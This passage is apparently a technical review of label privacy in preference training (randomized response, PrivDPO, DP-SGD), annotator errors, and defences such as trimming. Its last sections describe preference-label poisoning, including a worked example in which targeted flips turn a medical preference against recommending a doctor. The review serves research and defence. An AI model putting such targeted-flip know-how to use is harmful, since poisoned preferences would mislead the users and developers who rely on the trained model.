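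Most results come from a single random seed. In preliminary runs with other seeds, the standard deviation was around 1% for accuracy and below 5% for the margin. An accuracy gap of 0.8 points, like the one for Qwen2.5-3B at ε = 0.5, could easily be due to chance. But PrivDPO was more accurate than uncorrected training in all eighteen comparisons, and the differences in margin are far larger than the reported variation.

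### Larger margins and better answers

Models that differ little in accuracy can differ a lot in what they write. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare answers from models trained at ε = 0.5. For Qwen2.5-3B on HH-RLHF, GPT-4.1 preferred PrivDPO's answers to the uncorrected model's 69.6% of the time, although the two models ordered nearly the same share of pairs correctly. In DPO, a small implicit margin means that the model has changed little from its starting point, so the uncorrected model had probably changed its answers less.

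Across all models and datasets, PrivDPO won between 55.5% and 78.9% of comparisons with uncorrected training, and between 40.2% and 49.6% of comparisons with ordinary DPO. A developer could also make an uncorrected model move further from the reference model by lowering β, which this experiment kept at 0.1. The win rates therefore measure the benefit of the correction only at that β, and uncorrected training might do better at another value.

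Two other baselines show that an unbiased method can still add too much noise. Jiang and colleagues replaced PrivDPO's random values with two older methods for privatizing numbers, Duchi's mechanism and the Piecewise mechanism. Both keep the average push correct, but they are designed for inputs that can take any value in a range. The push here has only two possible values, so they add more noise than necessary. At ε = 1, Duchi's mechanism adds about five times as much variance to a push of 0.5 as PrivDPO does.

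At that budget, both baselines learned larger average margins than uncorrected training in every combination of model and dataset. But uncorrected training ordered held-out pairs more accurately than the Piecewise mechanism in all nine combinations, and more accurately than Duchi's in seven. Jiang and colleagues write that these mechanisms substantially outperform uncorrected flips, which is true of the margins but not of the accuracy. When a bias mostly preserves the order, correcting it can make the ranking worse if the correction adds too much variance.

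None of these runs used the noise-aware likelihood, which should use comparisons with large margins more efficiently than the unbiased loss does. The advantage might have been small here, because the average margins in these experiments were mostly below about 0.5, where the gradients of the two losses are almost exactly proportional.

### Larger models

Jiang and colleagues also trained larger Qwen2.5 models on HH-RLHF at ε = 0.5:

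| Parameters | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, PrivDPO | Margin, uncorrected | Margin, PrivDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 58.6% | 59.4% | 0.040 | 0.154 |
| 7 billion | 58.9% | 63.2% | 0.085 | 0.383 |
| 14 billion | 59.1% | 65.6% | 0.081 | 0.388 |
| 32 billion | 55.5% | 65.2% | 0.056 | 0.358 |

The correction helped more as the models grew, and at 32 billion parameters it raised accuracy by almost ten points. The theory of uncorrected training with unlimited labels doesn't predict such a large loss of accuracy in ordering responses. The gap may be this large because the same learning rate doesn't suit every size, or because the 32-billion-parameter run is an outlier. Without a non-private run at each size, the table can't show how much accuracy larger models lose to privacy. It shows only that the unbiased loss still works for them.

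Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the trained models reveal the labels. An attacker guessed the annotator's choice from how much training had raised the probability of each answer. They compared the attack's gain over the base model on training pairs with its gain on held-out pairs. For ordinary DPO, the gain was 7.4 to 9.8 percentage points larger on training pairs. At ε = 0.5, the difference was below 1 point for both PrivDPO and uncorrected flips. This attack is only a sanity check, since a stronger one might reveal more, but the formal guarantee doesn't depend on it.

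### Training for several passes

The equivalence with flipped labels holds for only one pass. On each further pass, PrivDPO draws new random numbers for the same clean labels, and the privacy budgets add up, so three passes at ε = 1 use a total budget of ε = 3.

A developer can reuse labels that were flipped once without using more of the privacy budget. For an evenly matched pair, a single flip at ε = 1 leaves a label worth 21% of a clean one. Splitting the same budget equally among three fresh readings instead gives a combined worth of about 8%.

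PrivDPO could avoid this problem by drawing one random number for each comparison and reusing it in later passes. Its updates would then depend on each choice only through one flipped label, as they do under randomized response.

Reusing training data also lets a network memorize the flipped labels, and the unbiased loss can fail when that happens. Jiang and colleagues used one pass and a low learning rate, and the average margins stayed below 0.6. Their results therefore don't show that the unbiased loss is safe for a reward model trained over many passes.

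### Noisy gradients as an alternative

DP-SGD, the standard method for training neural networks privately, leaves the labels unchanged. It computes the gradient for each example, shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, and adds random noise in every direction of the weight space before updating the model. This protects the whole record, including the prompt and answers, whereas flipping labels protects only the choice between answers.

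Jiang and colleagues tried DP-SGD with Qwen2.5-3B on HH-RLHF at ε = 16, a budget at which randomized response would flip about one label in nine million. Accuracy was 55%, compared with 64% without privacy, and the average margin was 0.01 instead of 0.39. Varying the limit on gradient length between 0.1 and 100 made no clear difference. Training also took six times as long, because DP-SGD handles each example's gradient separately.

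DP-SGD's poor result is consistent with its adding noise along billions of directions besides ∇h, the only direction in which an annotator's choice affects the gradient. The comparison is still somewhat unfair to DP-SGD, because it protects more and because Jiang and colleagues kept the batch size at 64 for every method. DP-SGD's noise per update shrinks in proportion to the number of examples in a batch, so a larger batch would have reduced it.

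*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* reports a better result for protecting the whole record. Its method applies privacy protection only while training a reward model, then uses that model to choose among answers from the unchanged starting model, so the privacy noise can't damage the language model. On HH-RLHF with Gemma-2B, the method did better than existing private baselines at every privacy budget tested.

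In October 2026, Qi and colleagues compared randomized response with DP-SGD using the World Values Survey. For each of 94 questions, the label was a group's median response on the survey's scale, rather than a choice between two answers, and they trained a language model to predict that label from 20 rewordings of the question. They randomized the labels with the version of randomized response for more than two options and used the ordinary, uncorrected loss.

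Qwen3.5-9B's lowest average error, as a share of the response scale, was 0.089 with randomized response, 0.145 with DP-SGD and 0.092 without privacy. But randomized response reached that score at ε = 16. With four options and 1,500 training examples, the expected number of changed labels at that setting is about 0.0005, so the model almost certainly trained on clean data. DP-SGD reached its best score at ε = 513, where its formal privacy guarantee is very weak. Each method ran once with a fixed seed, which may explain why randomized response appears slightly better than no privacy.

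A second test is more informative about flips. Qi and colleagues trained models to match the distribution of people's answers in Global OpinionQA, a set of opinion questions from many countries. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the starting model scored 0.686, and training without privacy raised this to 0.843. Training with randomized response raised it to 0.748 at ε = 1 and 0.836 at ε = 5. At ε = 1, randomized response kept about 40% of the improvement, even though it would replace the true label of a four-option question more than half the time.

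The survey experiment also has a flaw in its privacy accounting. As Qi and colleagues describe the method, it randomizes each training record separately, but all 20 rewordings of a question share one true label. At ε = 1 with four options, the true label would appear about 9.5 times in 20 and each of the others about 3.5 times. An observer who sees all the records can usually recover the true label, and learning from them is easier than learning from one randomized label per question. To protect the shared label with a budget of ε, the developer would have to randomize it once and copy the result to all 20 rewordings.

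### Evidence on explicit reward models

*Learning Where It Matters* (2026), like PrivDPO, reports results for DPO's implicit reward. It trained Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF with random flips. Without a correction, accuracy was 63.3% on the original labels, 62.3% at q = 0.1, 62.9% at 0.2, 58.5% at 0.3 and 57.0% at 0.4. This agrees fairly well with Jiang and colleagues' 58.8% at q = 0.27 and 54.6% at q = 0.38 for the same model and dataset. Dr. DPO, a variant of DPO intended for noisy preferences, was more accurate at every flip rate. It already led by 2.9 points with no added flips, so the flips alone don't account for its lead.

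Most published tests of explicit reward models train them without correcting for the flips. In Wu's tests, the smaller network lost half of its average margin at a flip rate of 16%, while a reward model based on Gemma-2-2B lost half only at about 33%. For a fully fitted model with unlimited labels, the formula for a single pair predicts that small margins halve at a flip rate of 25% and larger ones at lower rates. The smaller network's result would fit a typical margin of about 2.7. The Gemma result is above the formula's maximum of 25%, so limited data or incomplete training must also have affected that model's margins.

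Wu then tested how well the reward models trained on flipped labels could pick answers. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 answers, and each reward model picked the answer it scored highest from samples of different sizes. Wu scored the picks with a reward model trained on unflipped labels. The benefit of choosing from more answers shrank as the flip rate rose, and at 50% the picks were no better than random. But every model trained on flipped labels still gave its own picks higher scores as the sample grew, so a rising reward doesn't show that selection is working.

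*Beyond Binary Preferences* replaced some graded ratings with random ones. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a public test for reward models, fell from 84.3% to 80.4% when a quarter of the ratings were random, and to 75.7% when half were. If the labels were choices between two answers, replacing half of them at random would flip about a quarter (q = 0.25). The ratings have more than two levels, so the match is only approximate, but the moderate loss is in line with the other results on order.

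*PaTaRM* (2025) compared an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model with one that judges answers against written criteria. When half of the labels were flipped (q = 0.5), the Bradley–Terry model fell to chance on RewardBench, while the criteria-based model kept some ability to rank answers. That ability is useful to a developer, but it must come from what the model had learned earlier, because labels flipped at this rate contain no information about preferences.

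Researchers have tested the corrected losses much less on explicit reward models. The film-review test was easy and used a small language model, the Llama-based test of the noise-aware likelihood had no uncorrected model for comparison, and Nishimori and colleagues compared reward models only on images of digits. There appears to be no published comparison of the corrected and ordinary losses on randomly flipped labels that uses an explicit reward model of several billion parameters. Given the PrivDPO results, the correction would probably enlarge such a model's margins too, because the loss has the same form. The size of the gain is less certain, because developers often train explicit reward models with different learning rates and larger margins than DPO produces.

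## Other errors in the labels, and a wrong flip probability

In those experiments, the researchers knew the flip probability exactly and treated the original labels as correct. Real labels also contain annotators' mistakes. Correcting for the deliberate flips recovers what the annotators reported, including those mistakes.

Suppose annotators report the opposite of their considered preference with probability e, whatever the pair. Ordinary disagreement doesn't count as a mistake here, because the Bradley–Terry model already allows for it. The stored label is wrong when exactly one of the two reversals happens, which has probability

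q(1 − e) + e(1 − q) = q + e − 2qe.

At ε = 1 and e = 0.1, the total flip probability q + e − 2qe is 31.5%. The two reversals together multiply the distance between a win rate and one half by (1 − 2q)(1 − 2e). A loss that uses only q corrects only the first factor. With e = 0.1, the reward model then learns a margin of 1.83 instead of the intended 3, the same as in uncorrected training with 10% flips. Using q + e − 2qe in the loss would recover the intended margin. At ε = 1, an evenly matched pair would then need 7.3 labels for each error-free label, compared with 4.7 when e = 0.

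The error rate e is hard to correct for because nobody chooses it in advance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a rule of thumb that most real annotation noise is between 5% and 20%. That range is too wide to recover values from. If A wins 80% of the reported choices, the intended rate is 83% at e = 0.05 and 100% at e = 0.2, so the margin could be anywhere from 1.6 to infinite.

### Mistakes that depend on the pair

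Annotators also make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses labels that record which of two preferences is stronger. It raises the temperature of the Bradley–Terry model, which divides every margin by a constant, to simulate errors that are most common when the two strengths are close. On ordinary comparisons, this kind of error would be fairly harmless, because correcting for q would give margins that are all too small by the same factor, which a lower β could offset.

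Errors do more damage when they depend on something other than the margin. Suppose annotators would, on reflection, prefer the sound answer 90% of the time on every pair. On most pairs they make mistakes 2% of the time. On one pair in ten, the flaw in the worse answer takes work to find, and they make mistakes 40% of the time. The average error rate is 5.8%. With unlimited labels, a developer would learn these margins:

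| Pairs | Intended margin | Corrected for q only | Corrected for q and the average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to judge | 2.20 | 2.03 | 2.66 |
| Hard to judge | 2.20 | 0.32 | 0.37 |

Correcting every pair with the average error rate overcorrects the easy pairs and barely helps on the hard ones. One-sided mistakes can even reverse the ranking of two answers. Suppose 90% of people would prefer the sound answer, but half of them miss the flaw in the other one, and nobody makes the opposite mistake. The sound answer is then chosen only 45% of the time, and correcting for q recovers that 45% rather than the 90%.

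Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, simulated a similar problem with a reward that is a weighted sum of features. They made some flips depend on a feature unrelated to the true preference. The learned weights pointed about 34 degrees away from the true ones on average with both the ordinary and the unbiased loss, compared with 9 degrees when the labels had no errors. The unbiased loss did reduce the total error in the weights, from 0.67 to 0.56 times the length of the true weight vector.

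### Estimating an error rate for each pair

In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu and colleagues replace the single q of the noise-aware likelihood with a separate error rate eᵢ for each pair i. A logistic regression predicts eᵢ from the average and absolute difference of the two answers' lengths, of their log-probabilities under the language model, and of their implicit rewards. They reason that people make more mistakes on text that is long or hard to read. They alternate between training the regression and training the language model. When eᵢ exceeds one half, the loss pushes the model towards the answer marked as rejected. To combine this with deliberate flips, a developer could replace eᵢ with q + eᵢ − 2qeᵢ.

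Xu and colleagues prove that this loss has the same minimizer as training on clean labels if the error rates are right. They also prove that gradient descent quickly finds the right error rates if the predicted preferences are already right. Each theorem assumes the result of the other, so the theorems don't show that training can learn both the preferences and the error rates from the same labels.

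For their tests with added flips, they first removed the UltraFeedback pairs with similar scores, which left 42,400 of the 61,100 pairs. The table gives the percentage of clean test pairs that Pythia-1B ordered correctly.

| Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | Unbiased loss | Pair-specific rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2 | 70.1 | 73.1 |
| 10% | 61.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 |
| 20% | 58.6 | 61.7 | 69.8 |
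| 30% | 55.4 | 56.9 | 71.0 |
| 40% | 51.9 | 47.7 | 70.8 |

With 40% of labels flipped, the unbiased loss did worse than ordinary DPO. Results were similar for Llama-3.1-8B at that rate, with 65.0% for ordinary DPO, 64.0% for the unbiased loss and 78.9% for pair-specific rates.

The pair-specific method's accuracy hardly depends on the flip rate because these flips follow a rule that the regression can learn. Real mistakes are less regular, since an annotator misjudges some long answers and not others. Removing the close pairs also made the test easier.

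It is hard to tell whether a single label is a mistake. Suppose a developer knows a pair's true margin m and thinks the label is as likely to be reversed as not. Luo and colleagues prove that the developer's best guess about whether it is reversed will be wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|m|), which is 45% at a margin of 0.2 and 5% at a margin of 3. On close pairs, developers can detect mistakes only from a pattern across many labels.

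Their own method gives each comparison a weight between 1 (trusted) and 0 (reversed), and lowers it only when the model clearly contradicts the label. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for two passes over UltraFeedback comparisons with 30% of the labels randomly flipped, then compared its answers with those of ordinary DPO trained on unflipped labels. Their method won 55.1% of the time, the unbiased loss with the true flip rate won 40.0%, and ordinary DPO on the flipped labels won 34.5%. Repairing flips can't explain the whole gain, because the method also won 52.8% of the time without added flips, and at least half of the labels it down-weighted were not flipped. Its guarantees cover the direction of the reward weights but not their size, so they don't ensure value recovery.

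### When the assumed flip probability is wrong

A developer can use the wrong flip probability even when the flips are deliberate. Suppose an annotation program replaces the label with a coin toss 20% of the time. Half of the tosses match the original label, so the flip probability is q = 0.1. A developer who mistakes the 20% for the flip probability would assume q′ = 0.2.

If annotators prefer A with probability p, correcting with q′ gives

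1/2 + (p − 1/2)(1 − 2q)/(1 − 2q′).

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, A wins 82% of the stored labels, and the result depends on q′ as follows:

| Assumed q′ | Recovered win rate | Learned margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 1.52 |
| 0.05 | 86% | 1.78 |
| 0.1 (correct) | 90% | 2.20 |
| 0.15 | 96% | 3.11 |
| 0.2 | 103% | no finite value |

If q′ is too small, the margins stay partly shrunk. If it is too large, the margins become too large, and under either corrected loss they diverge for any pair whose stored win rate is at least 1 − q′. The error is smaller for close pairs. With q′ = 0.2, for example, a 55–45 pair is estimated at 57–43, and its margin is a third too large.

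A partial correction can still restore the correct order of two answers. In the earlier four-answer example, uncorrected training put B above A. Assuming q′ = 0.05 when the true flip probability is q = 0.1 puts A above B again, but by a margin of only 0.17 instead of 2.

Assuming flips that never happened can also make the learned weights less accurate. When Luo and colleagues simulated labels without flips, the error in the weights was 0.16 of their true length for the ordinary loss. It was 0.31 for the noise-aware likelihood and 0.45 for the unbiased loss, both of which assumed a positive flip rate.

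An error in q′ has a larger effect when privacy is stronger. If q′ is one percentage point too high, the corrected distance from one half is 4.5% too large at ε = 1, 9% at ε = 0.5 and 67% at ε = 0.1. A developer who needs only the order can avoid the problem with a symmetric loss, which doesn't use q.

### Checking the flips

Besides confusing coin tosses with flips, a developer might flip labels twice, once on the annotator's device and again on the server. At q = 0.1, this would raise the true flip rate to 18%. An outdated version of the program might not flip labels at all. Such errors can break the privacy promise and make the correction wrong. In the coin-toss example, a developer who believes that q is 0.2 promises annotators ε = 1.4, but they get the weaker protection of ε = 2.2.

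The simplest way to check the flip probability is to run the flipping program on made-up labels and count how many it flips. With 10,000 labels at ε = 1, the estimated probability has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. This tests the program, but not whether annotators' devices run it.

To test the whole process, a developer can mix in comparisons with an obvious answer, such as a correct reply against gibberish. The share of wrong stored labels among these pairs estimates q + e − 2qe, where e is the labelers' error rate on them. If e is 2%, the expected share at ε = 1 is 27.8% instead of 26.9%. With 1,000 such pairs, the standard error is 1.4 points. That is small enough to detect a device that never flips or runs the flipping step twice, but too large to separate q from careless clicking. The obvious pairs also can't measure mistakes on hard comparisons.

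Real labels provide a partial check on the assumed flip probability q′. Flips limit a reward model's expected agreement with new stored labels to 1 − q, so if a model agrees with clearly more than 1 − q′ of a large held-out set, q′ is too high. Lower agreement doesn't show whether q′ is right, because disagreement between people also reduces it.

### Tampering before and after the flips

Someone may also change labels on purpose. Zhou and colleagues consider an attacker who can inspect the dataset and change up to a fraction α of the labels to any value. They ask whether it matters if the attacker acts before or after the private flips.

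For a single pair, if an attacker alters 5% of the annotators' choices before the flips, A's win rate shifts by up to 5 points. Flipping multiplies this shift by 1 − 2q, and the correction restores it to its original size. If the attacker instead alters 5% of the stored labels, flipping doesn't shrink the shift, but the correction still divides it by 1 − 2q. The corrected win rate then moves by up to 10.8 points at ε = 1 and up to 100 points at ε = 0.1, which is enough to turn unanimous support for A into unanimous support for B.

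An annotator who deliberately enters a false label into an unmodified program tampers with the data before the flips. Someone who edits the database tampers with it afterwards, as does an annotator who modifies the program to send a chosen label without the random flip. Local privacy makes this last attack possible because the flipping happens on the annotator's side.

Zhou and colleagues prove bounds for the unbiased loss when the reward is a weighted sum of d features. Leaving out constants and the terms for confidence and regularization, the error in the margins of the compared pairs is at most of order

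- before the flips: √α/γ + √(d/n)/(γ(1 − 2q))
- after the flips: √α/(γ(1 − 2q)) + √(d/n)/(γ(1 − 2q))

Here γ is again the smallest slope of σ over the allowed margins. More labels shrink only the second term, not the damage from tampering. If an attacker alters a fraction α₁ of the labels before the flips and α₂ after them, the tampering term becomes [√α₁ + √α₂/(1 − 2q)]/γ. The training procedure is the same either way, so the developer doesn't need to know when the tampering happened.

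If the features vary by at least some minimum amount in every direction, the bounds on the weights grow with α instead of √α. The extra factor 1/(1 − 2q) for later tampering remains. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that this factor is unavoidable here, but suspect that its square root would be enough without the assumption about the features.

They tested the difference on GPT2-large with 1,697 synthetic comparisons between cautious and risky financial answers, altering 10% of the labels. A larger model then compared the trained model's answers with those of its starting model:

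| Privacy budget ε | Win rate, altered before the flips | Win rate, altered after the flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.6% ± 5.1 | 65.4% ± 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 64.4% ± 2.8 | 58.6% ± 2.6 |

The direction of the gap fits the theory, but at ε = 1 the gap is smaller than the variation between runs. The altered labels were also chosen at random, whereas the bounds allow an attacker to choose them. Later tampering did more harm here partly because it left more labels reversed, about 34% compared with 32% at ε = 1.

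### Labels that an attacker chooses

Correcting for random flips relies on every label having the same chance of reversal, but an attacker can target particular labels. Suppose 8% of a dataset concerns one medical topic, and annotators prefer answers that recommend a doctor 90% of the time. If an attacker reverses 5% of all labels, all of them on this topic and in favour of such answers, the win rate of these answers falls to 27.5%. A developer who learns that 5% of the labels are reversed and corrects with q = 0.05 gets an estimate of 25%, which is even further from the true 90%. This happens because the correction enlarges the majority in the labels, and on this topic the majority is now against recommending a doctor.

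*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* proposes a defence that doesn't try to identify the reversed labels. It assumes that the policy's log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, apart from normalization. Reversing a label then changes that comparison's DPO gradient by β times the difference between the two answers' features, whatever the policy's current weights. The size of this change, s, is the same whether or not the label was reversed, so the developer can compute it before training. The method removes the K comparisons with the largest s or, in a softer version, gives them less weight.

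The guarantee covers every possible choice of up to K reversed labels among N. The training gradient differs from that of ordinary DPO on the full clean data by at most

(S + Ks*)/N + Ks*/(N − K),

where S is the sum of the K largest values of s, and s* is the next largest. The first term bounds the effect of discarding clean comparisons, and the second bounds the effect of reversed labels that remain. If training stays in a bounded region where the loss has enough curvature, this also limits how far the final policy can drift from the clean one. The guarantee fails if the attacker reverses more than K labels.

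This doesn't prove that trimming beats ordinary DPO, for which the same reasoning gives a smaller gradient bound, S/N. Trimming helps when the discarded comparisons largely duplicate what the model learns from the rest, which depends on the data and the attack.

The experiments used 160,000 comparisons from a dataset of Reddit posts, with 30% of the labels reversed. The table gives the KL divergence from the clean policy, so lower is better. In the second column the attacker reversed the labels with the largest s, and in the third it chose labels to steer the model towards a particular policy. The penalty pulls the weights towards the starting model.

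| Method | Random | Largest s | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Unbiased loss, q = 0.3 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trimming | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Penalty only | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming and penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

The unbiased loss was the best method against random flips but the worst against both attacks. Trimming worked very well when the attacker reversed exactly the comparisons that trimming removes. In the targeted attack, trimming removed only 42% of the reversed labels and did worse than ordinary DPO. Most of the improvement against that attack came from the penalty.

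A developer who flips labels for privacy could combine trimming with the unbiased loss. Altering a stored label changes that loss's gradient by s/(1 − 2q). This is the same enlargement that Zhou and colleagues found, and it doesn't change the ranking of comparisons by s. K would then need to cover only the tampered labels, because the loss already accounts for the random flips.
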